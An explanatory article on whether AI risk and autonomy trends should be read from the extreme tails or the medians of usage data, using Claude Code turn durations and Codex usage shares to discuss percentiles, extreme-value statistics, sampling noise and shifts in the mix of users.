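# Should AI risk trends be read from extreme tails or typical usage?

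## What do the extremes of AI usage data show, and why is reading them disputed?

AI usage data are records of what people do with AI systems after release: how many people use a product, what they ask for, how long the system works on a request, and how often a person steps in. The companies that run the systems hold almost all of these records, and outsiders mostly see only the statistics they choose to publish. Policymakers and safety researchers read those statistics for signs of growing capability and risk, since tests before release cannot show how people will use a system afterwards. The statistics reduce millions of records to a few numbers. Some describe ordinary use and others describe the most extreme use, and the two can diverge.

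Typical and extreme usage moved apart in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). An agent here is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, takes a user's instruction, then reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic tracked how long each such stretch of work lasted, called the turn duration, across all interactive use of Claude Code from late September 2025 into February 2026.

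The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, staying between 40 and 55. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. The 99.9th percentile, smoothed over seven days, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

A percentile is the value below which a given share of observations falls. Suppose eleven invented turns last 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 45, 50, 70, 120, 300 and 1,500 seconds. The median, or 50th percentile, is the middle value, 45 seconds. The upper tail is the small share of observations with the highest values, which here is the single turn of 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes. If that turn lasted 45 minutes instead, the median would still be 45 seconds, because it depends only on the middle value, but the mean, or average, would rise from 200 seconds to 309.

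Eleven turns are too few to estimate a 99.9th percentile, because only one turn in a thousand lies above it. In a sample of 100,000 turns, that is 100 turns. If those 100 now run past 45 minutes, the percentile can rise from 25 minutes to 45 even if the other 99,900 don't change. Anthropic's flat median is therefore consistent with the near-doubling of its 99.9th percentile, and the dispute is over which of the two deserves attention.

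### The case for the tail, and the objection

Anthropic called the tail "the more revealing signal", reasoning that the longest turns come from the most ambitious uses of Claude Code and "point to where autonomy is heading". Autonomy here means the degree to which an agent operates without human direction and oversight. Anthropic said the flat median could reflect Claude Code's fast growth. New users give the agent less latitude than experienced users do, so a steady inflow of them could keep the median flat even as individual users handed over more and more work.

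Anthropic also called turn duration "an imperfect proxy for autonomy". Faster models and subagents, helper agents that work in parallel, shorten the turns needed for the same job, while harder tasks lengthen them. The published figure combines these effects. Anthropic did not attribute the rise to better models alone, because turn duration climbed smoothly across model releases and a pure capability effect should have produced jumps.

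The headings were less precise than the text. The heading "Claude Code is working autonomously for longer" describes little more than the top one per cent of turns. Anthropic's summary also refers to the longest-running "sessions", though the chart measures turns and a session usually contains several. The Decoder's news report *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* repeated that mistake in its own chart caption.

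*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* quickly drew objections on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In a thread opened by jbredeche, a commenter named louiereederson asked of the 99.9th percentile, "Does it measure capability, or just how extreme users use Claude?" The commenter was more suspicious because the lower percentiles showed no clear trend. The proposed remedy was to show the percentiles by cohort, meaning a group of users who started on the same date and are followed over time. Nobody can join a cohort later, so new users could not be the cause of a rise in its 99.9th percentile.

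The figure is a percentile of turns, not of users as the comment treats it, and this arguably strengthens the concern. A few people who give the agent long jobs all day could account for most of the top 0.1% of turns, and the chart doesn't show how many people produced those turns.

Another commenter, dmbche, alleged cherry-picking, citing a short window, a small and unrepresentative pool of data, and no demonstration that long turns indicate autonomy. The complaints about the short window and the undemonstrated link are fair. But the pool is not small, since the chart covers all interactive use of Claude Code. Anthropic also reported the flat median just before the rising tail and put the other percentiles in an appendix, so it was not hiding inconvenient numbers.

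In jbredeche's thread, bpodgursky pointed out that most tasks do not take long. Quick questions and tiny bug fixes take under a minute because the jobs are small, and a better model will not make them take ten. If that is right, the median turn could stay near 45 seconds through almost any improvement in the models, so its flatness is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

A different complaint, from a commenter named Havoc, was that minutes mean little unless they are adjusted for speed, since the same job might take six hours on a hobbyist's tiny computer and twenty seconds on a specialised chip. Another user, dcre, replied that recent Claude models produce text at similar speeds, and that correcting for speed would not settle the matter anyway, because a smarter model may need less text to reach the same result. dcre saw the 99.9th percentile as a deliberate way to capture the combined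 effect of model, software, choice of task, experience and trust. But because the measure combines these five causes, it cannot show on its own which of them changed.

Records of coding agents often have long upper tails. In the *TraceLab* (2026) traces, the average session has just over 9 requests and the session at the 99th percentile has 137. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data on its own coding agent, Codex, and adds up all the agent time each person set running in a day. It counts parallel agents separately, so one person can exceed 24 hours. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours a day and the employee at the 99th percentile ran it for about 71 hours.

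The 99th-percentile figure had grown by nearly 88% since early April, or about 33 hours. The median employee ended up at 2.5 hours, so they gained at most that much, and the gap between the top and the middle widened in hours. Yet Johnston and colleagues report that the lower percentiles grew faster in proportion, so a chart of growth rates would show the middle catching up. Claude Code's median was flat, so the two measures do not conflict there. In other cases, a reader told that "the tail is growing fastest" needs to know whether the claim refers to hours or per cent.

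### Capability, common use and harm

Much of the argument comes from people using the same number to answer different questions, such as what a model can do, how people commonly use it, or how much harm results.

The top of the distribution is the natural place to look for evidence of capability, because one success at a hard task proves that it is possible, which no number of easy requests can do. The newsletter Latent Space took this approach in *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, presenting the data as Anthropic's version of the work of METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete. But a long turn is not necessarily a successful one. An agent that hangs for 45 minutes raises the 99.9th percentile of turn duration as much as one that spends the same time building a working program. When Anthropic had Claude sort a large sample of user interruptions by reason,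 17% were complaints that Claude was slow, hanging or excessive.

Agents can also operate less autonomously than they are able to. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can choose how independently an agent operates without changing its capabilities. A product that asks permission before every command will have short turns however good its model is.

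Median turn duration is the obvious measure of common use, but it gives more weight to heavy users, because someone who types a hundred instructions counts a hundred times. It can also stay flat while ordinary use changes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, which includes the months when the tail rose. Over those seven months, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%, and the estimated market value of the work in an average session rose by 27%. Anthropic concedes that the value estimates are coarse. Still, typical work changed a good deal over the period, even though the median turn duration stayed flat for at least the first months.

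Turn duration is least informative about harm, which depends on what an action does, whether anyone can undo it and how often it happens. For the February study, Anthropic also had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions that agents took through the company's public programming interface, on scales from 1 to 10. Routine monitoring of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, so an agent that watches a server all night would rank among the longest runs while posing little risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

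Averages are no more reliable here. Only 0.8% of the rated actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample. Anthropic warns that its averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier". For privacy, it also excludes any group of actions that too few customers perform, so the published figures omit the rarest uses, which may include some of the most dangerous. Many of the riskiest groups that do appear are probably security tests that pose no real danger.

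Neither the median nor the extreme percentiles measure exposure, the amount of use during which a harm could occur. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If each user's chance of causing an accident had stayed constant, accidents would have grown by the same factor, even if the median and the 99.9th percentile had not changed. A statistic can therefore be good evidence about capability but nearly useless as evidence about harm, or the reverse.

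### Leading indicator or selection artifact

The claim that the longest turns "point to where autonomy is heading" treats the tail as a leading indicator, a measure whose changes precede and help predict changes in something else. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) similarly presents the habits of OpenAI's own staff, who have easy access to strong tools, as a likely picture of everyone's work later on, although Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is not representative of the typical organisation today. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the products they are measuring, a point that The Next Web made about the Codex figures and that applies equally to Claude Code.

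The sceptics suspect that the apparent trend is a selection artifact, caused by a change in which cases are counted rather than in the behaviour being studied. Suppose experienced programmers have always given Claude Code long jobs, and more of them signed up in the autumn of 2025. The 99.9th percentile would rise although no user behaved differently. This is plausible because, in Anthropic's June data, each prompt from a novice set off about 5 actions by Claude and each prompt from an expert about 12. A modest change in who is using Claude Code can therefore change how long the agent works.

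A change in what counts as a turn would have the same effect. Johnston and colleagues include pauses of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses and drop longer ones, which they attribute mostly to agents being paused or waiting for the user. The rule is sensible, but if they had raised the cut-off to an hour halfway through the period, daily running times could have jumped even if nobody's work had changed.

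Whether to correct for a change in the mix of users depends on the question. An influx of heavy users distorts estimates of whether Claude became more capable or whether a given person now trusts it with more, so those estimates need to adjust for it. But if the purpose is to count long, lightly supervised runs because accidents may happen in them, the added runs belong in the count, since it hardly matters who started them.

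The February chart pools all users. The most direct way to separate the two readings would be to compute the same percentiles within fixed cohorts, as louiereederson asked, and within fixed types of task. If the rise appeared in both, it would be hard to attribute to a changing mix of users and tasks. Anthropic showed that this general kind of comparison is feasible in its June study, where the link between expertise and actions per prompt held after controlling for type of work, task value, month, occupation and model family. It would also help to know how many different people produce the longest turns, and how many of those turns end in finished work.

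Passing those checks would show that the rise is real, but not that it predicts anything. People who call the tail a leading indicator need to name the measure it predicts, such as the median turn a year later, scores on capability tests or reports of accidents, and say roughly how long the delay should be. That measure then has to move after the tail does, and the tail has to predict it better than the measure's own past values do. The Claude Code series contains one rise of about three months, with a partial fall after mid-January, and a single episode cannot establish such a pattern.

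## How does the top of a distribution move when behaviour has not changed?

A rise in the tail can predict something only if it reflects a real change in how people or agents work. But a product that gains users collects more data every month, and some statistics rise with the amount of data even if behaviour stays the same.

Suppose every turn has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting longer than 45 minutes. In a month with 1,000 turns, about one will pass 45 minutes. In a month with a million, about 1,000 will, and the longest will probably run far past 45 minutes, so the maximum goes up. The share of users with at least one such turn also goes up if people use the product more. Someone who runs 10 turns a month has a 1% chance of having one, and someone who runs 100 has a 9.5% chance. But the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes in both months, because one turn in a thousand is longer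 than that however many turns there are.

The maximum, the percentile and the share of users can all seem to measure extreme use, but only the percentile is unaffected by volume.

### How fast records grow

*Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) starts from a simple formula for the maximum. If n observations are independent and come from the same distribution, the largest is below some value x only when all n are. If each observation has probability F(x) of falling below x, the chance that they all do is F(x)ⁿ. At the 99.9th percentile F(x) is 0.999, so a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing nothing higher. For a sample of 10,000, the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

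How far the record climbs depends on the shape of the tail. The simplest case is the exponential distribution, which describes turns that are equally likely to end in the next second however long they have already run. If n of these turns start at once, with a mean duration of θ, the wait for the first to finish averages θ/n. The wait for the next averages θ/(n−1), and so on until one turn is left, which takes a further θ on average. The expected maximum is the sum of these waits, θ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which for large n is very close to θ(ln n + 0.577), where ln is the natural logarithm.

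The same sum shows why a percentile does not depend on n. If we stop adding when one turn in a thousand is still running, we get the 99.9th percentile, which is about θ ln 1,000, or 6.9θ.

A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thinner tail. The expected maximum of n draws is roughly σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation. This formula somewhat overestimates the maximum even for large samples, because the correction terms shrink very slowly. A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail, in which the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x^α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The maximum grows in proportion to n^(1/α).

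| Distribution | Expected maximum of n draws | 1,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws | 99.9th percentile, any n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (distance above the mean) | roughly σ√(2 ln n) | 3.7σ by the formula, 3.2σ in fact | 5.3σ by the formula, 4.9σ in fact | 3.1σ |
| Exponential with mean θ | θ(ln n + 0.577) | 7.5θ | 14.4θ | 6.9θ |
| Pareto with α = 2 and minimum m | about 1.77m√n | 56m | 1,772m | 32m |

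If the shortest turn in the Pareto case lasted one minute, the expected length of the longest turn would be just under an hour in a sample of 1,000 turns and about 30 hours in a sample of a million, even though behaviour is the same in both.

Coding agents are probably closer to the Pareto row than to the exponential one. In an exponential distribution, the 99.9th percentile is about ten times the median, but in Anthropic's Claude Code data it had reached about 60 times the median by January. This suggests that record turns depend strongly on volume, though it does not prove that the tail follows a power law, since other heavy-tailed distributions could give the same ratio.

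Records also stay unreliable as data accumulate. An average varies less in a larger sample, but Majumdar and colleagues show that the spread of the maximum stays the same in the exponential case and grows as fast as the maximum in the Pareto case. A month with more turns is more likely to hold the record. If June has five times as many turns as January and nothing else differs, June's record will be the longer one with probability 5/6.

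An order statistic is a value defined by its rank in a sample. The maximum is the simplest example, and the tenth-largest turn is another. Both drift upward with volume because their ranks stay fixed while the sample grows. The 99.9th percentile is also an order statistic, but its rank changes with the sample size. It is roughly the 1,000th-largest of a million turns and the 2,000th-largest of two million.

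So adding more turns of the same kind would not explain the rise in Claude Code's 99.9th percentile. Growth could still have raised it by changing who used Claude Code or what they used it for. The longest run ever recorded, by contrast, could increase merely because there were more turns.

### How noisy a tail percentile is

A percentile with no upward drift can still jump about from month to month. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, a guide for analysts of online experiments at Microsoft and elsewhere, give the usual formula for its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance:

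√(p(1−p)/n) / f(q)

Here p is the percentile written as a fraction, such as 0.999, n is the number of independent observations, and q is the value of the percentile, such as 45 minutes. The density at q, f(q), measures how closely packed observations are there. The top of the fraction is the chance error in the share of observations below q, and dividing by the density converts it into an error in minutes. Being a few ranks off hardly matters near the median, where turns lie close together, but it matters more in the tail, where neighbouring turns may be many minutes apart.

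For the Pareto distribution in the table, the standard error of the 99.9th percentile is 1.6% of its value with a million independent turns and 29% with 3,000. The median of those 3,000 turns has a standard error below 1%. When two months of 3,000 turns each are compared, the 99.9th percentile's change has a standard error of about 41%, so an apparent rise by half would not be unusual even if behaviour had not changed.

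In practice analysts have to estimate the density, which is hardest in the tail, where they have the least data. Deng and colleagues recommend a method that uses ranks instead. In a million independent turns, a 95% confidence interval for the 99.9th percentile runs from about the 1,062nd-largest turn to about the 938th-largest, and those two turns will usually have similar durations. In 5,000 turns it runs from about the ninth-largest turn to the largest, so its upper end is as unstable as the sample maximum.

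All of this assumes that turns are independent, but turns by the same person rarely are. Someone who gives an agent one very large job will probably give it another. If every user contributes m observations, the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + (m−1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between observations from the same user. ρ is 0 if one person's turns are no more alike than turns by different people, and 1 if they are identical. The same adjustment applies to percentiles, except that ρ then measures how strongly turns above the percentile cluster in the same people.

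If 10,000 users run 100 turns each and ρ is 0.1, the million turns carry about as much information as 92,000 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they carry about as much as 20,000, and the standard error in the Pareto example is 11%, up from 1.6% for independent turns. More turns from the same users would add little information.

Deng and colleagues consider even this formula too simple for real data, because users differ widely in how much they contribute. They simulated 1,000 groups, some with a couple of observations and others with around 30. Treating every observation as independent gave a standard error of 0.0052 for the average, when the true value was 0.0090. In a simulation of a heavy-tailed measure with 100 users, a standard resampling method produced 95% confidence intervals for the 95th percentile that contained the true value only 86% of the time. With 1,000 users, the figure was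 94%. The 99.9th percentile is harder to estimate than the 95th and needs even more users.

### The share of users with one big task

In their Codex study, Johnston and colleagues estimated how long each request would have taken an experienced human without AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users on personal plans who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The share who sent at least one request estimated at one hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

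A user who sends more prompts has more chances to cross either threshold. If each prompt has the same probability p of being that large, and prompts are independent, the chance that a user sends at least one in n prompts is

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

If all users are alike and p never changed, n must grow by a factor of ln(1−0.702)/ln(1−0.354), or about 2.8, for the one-hour share to rise from 35.4% to 70.2%. Someone who sent 20 prompts in December would need to send about 55 in May. For the eight-hour share, the same calculation gives a factor of about 14, or an increase from 20 prompts to roughly 280.

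Heavier use could explain the whole rise in the one-hour share, even if nobody set the agent larger tasks. It is a much less likely explanation for the eight-hour share, because that share would have reached only 5.7% if volume per user had grown 2.8 times and nothing else had changed.

Public figures on volume are rough. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that weekly users had more than tripled since early February, while weekly tokens, the pieces of text the model processes, had grown fivefold. Tokens per user therefore grew at most 1.7-fold in about a month, which makes a 2.8-fold rise in prompts over five months easy to believe. But tokens are a poor measure of prompts because bigger tasks use more tokens, and the month may have been unusual because it followed the release of a new model.

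Differences between users make volume a weaker explanation. If everyone's volume grows by the same factor, these differences can only raise the growth required. If a quarter of users never set the agent a task of an hour or more, the others would need 4.3 times as many prompts, rather than 2.8, to produce the same rise. The extra prompts come largely from people who have already crossed the threshold, and those prompts add nothing to the share.

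Comparing the growth of eight-hour and one-hour requests doesn't require knowing the volume. If users were identical, the figures would imply that the average user sent about 14 times as many eight-hour requests in May as in December, and 2.8 times as many one-hour requests. More prompts of the same kind would have multiplied both by the same factor. Differences among users would change the size of the gap, but it is good evidence that the mix shifted toward large requests, or at least toward requests that the model rated as large.

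Johnston and colleagues had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and estimate the minutes of hands-on work. No human timed the tasks. To check the model, they had it estimate times for 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. The estimates tended to be longer than the solvers' times, which Johnston and colleagues attribute partly to the solvers being expert competitors.

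These correlations support Johnston and colleagues' modest conclusion that the model can tell simple tasks from complicated ones. They don't show that a task rated at eight hours would take eight hours, because self-contained puzzles that experts race to finish are very different from a day's work on somebody's software. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact" in its post on the data.

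Counting users with at least one large request also magnifies the rating model's mistakes. If it wrongly puts one short prompt in a thousand above eight hours, a user with 20 prompts has a 2% chance of being counted by mistake, which is about the same as the December figure. At 280 prompts the chance is 24%, close to the May figure. Nothing in the study suggests that the error rate is this high, but the Codeforces test could not have ruled it out.

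An average is less sensitive to errors in individual estimates. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated that the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take people an average of about 90 minutes each without AI. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that average. But a single estimate that is far too high is enough to count a user in the Codex shares, however many of their other estimates are too low.

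The sample also adds some uncertainty, because it covers 0.1% of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and the data for February and March are partial. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put weekly users of all kinds at more than 5 million in early June, over six times the level when the desktop app launched in February. A 0.1% sample might therefore include a few thousand people in May and only several hundred in December. If the December sample had 500 users, 2.1% would be ten or eleven people, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to nearly 4%. The factor of 14 could then be anything from about 7 to 30, so "fourteenfold" is much too precise. Even a factor of 7 is well above 2.8, so the conclusion about the eight-hour share still holds.

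Prompts in the same conversation are not independent either. In May, the first prompt of a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of work, because people tend to ask for the main task first and then refine it. Growth in the number of conversations would therefore raise the shares more than the same growth in follow-up messages.

The share of conversations that open with an eight-hour request would be a better measure of changed behaviour, since it does not rise just because people start more conversations. Drawing the same number of prompts at random from each user before counting would also work. The published shares are still the right figures for measuring how many people have handed an agent a day's work at least once.

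### Choosing the percentile after seeing the data

OpenAI charted the Codex estimates at four thresholds: 30 minutes, one hour, four hours and eight hours. In their abstract, Johnston and colleagues led with the longest, saying that the eight-hour share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. The one-hour share began at 35.4%, so it could not even have tripled without exceeding 100%. But it rose more in percentage points, by about 35 compared with 23.5 for the eight-hour share.

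Part of this contrast is arithmetic. The share of users who have experienced an event grows almost in proportion to volume while the event is rare, but more slowly once it is common, because most new events then happen to users already counted. The rarest threshold therefore tends to show the fastest proportional growth even when behaviour is constant, so a writer who picks the threshold with the largest multiple will usually pick one in the far tail.

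Percentiles don't have this built-in drift, but the one that moved most may just be the noisiest. In the Pareto example with 3,000 turns, the standard error is about 1% for the median, 9% for the 99th percentile and 29% for the 99.9th. If behaviour has not changed, an analyst who computes all three and reports the one that moved most will nearly always report the 99.9th. About half the time it will have risen, which the analyst could mistake for evidence that extremes are accelerating.

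Checking many percentiles also makes a false alarm more likely. If a test has a 5% chance of finding a change that isn't there, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, by the same formula as for the Codex shares. Neighbouring percentiles share most of their data and tend to move together, so the chance for 20 of them would be lower than 64%, but still higher than for a single test. If someone chose a percentile because it had risen, it will also tend to fall back afterwards, since luck probably contributed to the rise.

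Analysts can avoid most of this by choosing the percentile before they look at the data, or by publishing every percentile. Anthropic published them all for Claude Code, and a climb that continues for three months does not look like sampling noise. But Anthropic singled out the 99.9th percentile as the revealing one in the same publication that showed it rising, so the chart that suggested the idea cannot also test it. Data from after February can be used for that test, as long as the percentile and the definition of a turn stay the same.

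### Why small groups fill both ends of a ranking

The same problem arises when analysts rank groups, such as companies, occupations or countries, rather than individual turns. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) traces a series of serious mistakes to ignorance of the formula for the standard error of an average, σ/√n, where n is the size of the group. Averages vary more for small groups than for large ones, so small groups tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of a ranking.

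His best-known example is kidney cancer in American counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest both have small populations, where a few deaths change the rate a lot. A county of 100 people with no kidney cancer deaths has one of the lowest rates in the country, and a single death would give it one of the highest. Both groups are also mostly rural and lie in the Midwest, South and West, often next to each other, so clean air and fresh food are a poor explanation for the low rates.

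A similar mistake about small schools was more expensive. Small schools were over-represented among the best performers, and by 2001 the Gates Foundation had given about $1.7 billion to education projects as part of its support for smaller schools. Wainer and Harris Zwerling examined fifth-grade reading scores at 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest, four times as many as expected if size made no difference, but so were nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools. Across all the schools, size had essentially no relation to fifth-grade scores. In eleventh grade, larger schools did somewhat better.

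Rankings of AI use are prone to the same error. Suppose that at every company that uses an agent, each turn has a 1% chance of running past some length. A company with 50 turns has about a 9% chance of recording two or more long ones, which would give it a rate of at least 4%. A company with 50,000 turns will almost certainly have a rate between 0.9% and 1.1%. In a table of a few hundred customers, small companies would fill both the top places and the bottom ones, where they would have no long turns at all. An investigator who visited only the top ten might find plausible reasons for their high rates, even though the differences were due to chance.

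Anthropic excludes actions that few customers perform, which also removes some of the groups most likely to look extreme by chance. A less drastic remedy is to plot each group's figure against its size, as Wainer does with cancer rates and county population. Chance variation then forms a triangle, wide where groups are small and narrow where they are large, and a group deserves attention if it falls outside the triangle. Wainer also cites Kelley's equation, which places the best estimate for a group between its observed value and the overall average, closer to the average when the group's data are less reliable.

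A new product also has few users in its early months, so its tail percentiles will swing more at first and settle as it grows. A low first month followed by higher ones can look like the start of a trend, so the choice of starting month deserves as much suspicion as the choice of percentile.

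## Can new users move the tail, or hide a change in the middle?

More turns of the same kind would not change the 99.9th percentile, but new users may bring different kinds of turns. This can cause a composition shift, in which an agent's statistics change because the mix of people or tasks has changed, even if nobody changes how they use it. A composition shift can raise or lower the tail. It can also keep the median the same while ordinary users are changing their habits.

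### A mixture of light and heavy sessions

Imagine a coding agent with two kinds of session. In the light ones, which are the great majority, people ask questions and request small fixes. In the heavy ones, they hand over long jobs. Let w be the share of all turns that come from heavy sessions, and S(q) the chance that a turn in a heavy session lasts longer than q. If light turns practically never last that long, the 99.9th percentile is the value of q that solves

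w · S(q) = 0.001

because heavy turns longer than q then make up one turn in a thousand.

This invented example uses numbers that resemble Claude Code's. Light and heavy turns are both exponentially distributed, with means of 65 seconds and 11.5 minutes respectively, and w is 5%. For an exponential distribution, S(q) is e^(−q/mean), so the 99.9th percentile is 11.5 × ln(0.05/0.001), or about 45 minutes. The median is about 48 seconds.

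Now suppose the number of turns doubles and all the new turns are light. The heavy share halves to 2.5%, and the 99.9th percentile falls to about 37 minutes, even though the heavy users haven't changed their behavior. The median drops by less than two seconds.

The same equation gives two explanations for a rise from 25 minutes to 45. Heavy users' average run may have grown from 6.4 minutes to 11.5, or the share of heavy turns may have grown from 0.9% to 5%.

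| Invented example | Earlier month, if heavy turns were shorter | Earlier month, if heavy turns were rarer | Later month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy share of turns | 5% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Mean heavy turn | 6.4 min | 11.5 min | 11.5 min |
| Median | 48 s | 46 s | 48 s |
| 95th percentile | 4.0 min | 3.4 min | 4.4 min |
| 99th percentile | 10 min | 6 min | 19 min |
| 99.9th percentile | 25 min | 25 min | 45 min |

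The median and the 99.9th percentile alone can't show which explanation is right. The 99th percentile differs between the two earlier months, but only because the example assumes exactly two kinds of session with exponential durations, and real usage is messier.

Even a complete set of percentiles would not show whether anyone's behaviour had changed. Every percentile would be the same whether people with 11.5-minute runs had replaced those with 6.4-minute runs or the original people had started giving the agent longer jobs. A larger share of heavy use need not come from new users either, since existing users may hand over long jobs more often.

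Anthropic cited the smoothness of the rise as evidence against a pure capability effect, but that doesn't rule out a change in the mix of users. Such a change would probably be smooth too, because people join every day.

Still, newcomers are unlikely to have caused the whole rise. If they doubled the number of turns while existing users kept a heavy share of 0.9%, about 9% of the newcomers' turns would have to be heavy for the overall share to reach 5%. That is ten times the existing users' rate. Yet people new to Claude Code let it work without approval less often than people with hundreds of sessions do. An unusual minority of newcomers could still be responsible, such as programmers who had learned to delegate with a rival agent before they switched.

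If most newcomers do delegate less, user growth was lowering the tail during the months when it rose, and the rise among existing users was larger than the published rise. In the invented example, if newcomers with no heavy sessions supplied half of the later month's turns, then among everyone else's turns, 10% would be heavy and the 99.9th percentile would be 53 minutes.

### Did newcomers hold the median steady?

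Anthropic suggested that cautious newcomers were keeping the median flat, and quite small differences could produce this effect. Suppose existing users' light turns lengthened from an average of 65 seconds to 80, while newcomers supplied half of all light turns and averaged 53 seconds. If heavy turns still made up 5% of the total, the median would stay at 48 seconds, even though existing users' light turns had lengthened by 23% on average.

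The offset would not have to be exact, because Claude Code's median moved between 40 and 55 seconds, a range wide enough to hide a modest trend.

The published data show that newcomers approve more actions by hand, but not that they have shorter turns. If turn length includes the time Claude spends waiting for approval, close supervision could even make turns longer. Anthropic would need to publish the median turn length separately for new and experienced users to support its explanation.

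New users may also be unnecessary to explain a flat median, because a large increase in long jobs can leave it almost unchanged without them. In the invented example, tripling the heavy share from 5% to 15% would raise the median only to about 56 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile would reach 58 minutes. A flat median is therefore compatible with a hidden change in ordinary use, but it is not evidence of one.

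### The fall after mid-January

The 99.9th percentile declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggested two reasons. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work tasks. Anthropic thought both probably contributed, along with other factors it had not identified.

Anthropic's February announcement of a $30 billion funding round is further evidence that the user base changed. The company said that weekly active users of Claude Code had doubled since 1 January and that business subscriptions had quadrupled, so the mix of customers had changed as well as their number.

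The growth was also large enough to explain the fall. Anthropic's study puts the 99.9th percentile at about 42 minutes when it compares Claude Code with tests of model capability. In the invented example, the percentile falls from 45 minutes to 42 when the share of heavy turns drops from 5% to 3.9%. If newcomers supplied half the turns, they would cause that drop by running heavy turns a little over half as often as existing users did.

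But Claude Code was also growing fast in the autumn, when the tail was rising. If new users dilute the tail, they should have diluted it then too. Anthropic reported that in November, six months after its public release, Claude Code reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year). Revenue is not a count of users, but the number of users almost certainly grew too.

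One possible explanation is that people who joined in January were lighter users than those who joined in the autumn, which the jump in business subscriptions makes plausible. Another is that existing users were extending their runs quickly enough in the autumn to outweigh the dilution, and then extended them more slowly. Turn durations by type of customer would help to decide between these explanations, but Anthropic did not publish them.

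Latent Space read the chart as a dip that coincided with the jump in users, followed by a rebound when Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in February. If the rebound is real, dilution cannot fully explain the pattern, because a new model does not remove the new users. A real rebound would also suggest that models affect the tail more than the smooth rise implied. But a few weeks of a smoothed series are weak evidence.

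The holiday explanation has some indirect support. Anthropic's June Economic Index (2026) found that personal use of Claude's chat product and Cowork, its agent for general office work, rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Personal use of Claude Code rose similarly, from a lower base. At weekends, its users did less backend architecture and debugging of programming interfaces, and more game-making, quantitative trading and design of AI agents.

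People bring different projects to Claude Code in their free time. The June data don't show that those projects produce longer turns, though Anthropic could easily check by comparing the 99.9th percentile on Saturdays and Tuesdays. The February chart can't show a difference between weekends and weekdays, because its seven-day average always includes one weekend. The holidays could at most explain the peak and the fall that followed, since the tail had been climbing since October.

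Higher usage limits over the holidays, which the February study does not mention, could also have raised the tail, but their timing does not fit the later decline well. According to Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025), limits doubled from 25 to 31 December for individual subscribers on paid plans, in both Claude Code and chat, but not for team and enterprise customers. This could have let individuals finish jobs that would otherwise have hit a limit, or given their projects more weight relative to companies' work. But the increase would have stopped affecting a seven-day average about a week after 31 December, before the decline began.

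### When average task value falls

Changes in the mix of users can distort measures of typical use too. In *Learning curves*, the March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that the average value of a task on Claude.ai, its consumer chat product, had fallen from $49.3 to $47.9. New users could lower this average even if existing users were trusting Claude with work as important as before.

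The definition of value makes that conclusion unsafe. Anthropic matches each conversation to a task in a standard American list of occupations and assigns it the average hourly wage of the workers who do that task. Computing the moisture content of food, for instance, is valued at $26.15 because only food science technicians do it. The figure is the same whether a technician or a chief executive asks, and whether Claude does the job well or badly. As long as the wage table stays fixed, the average can change only if the mix of tasks changes.

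Anthropic attributed the fall mostly to an increase in simple factual questions, such as sports results and the weather, and to coding moving from Claude.ai to its programming interface, or API. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Work barely changed, from 46% to 45%, according to the chart values in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

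Casual newcomers do not account for all of this. If they had only added personal conversations to November's usage, enough to raise personal use to 42%, work would have fallen to 41% and coursework to 17%. Part of the remaining change came from the school calendar. Anthropic found that coursework fell 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on a break and 5 points where the term was under way. The sample week in February also overlapped with the company's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users.

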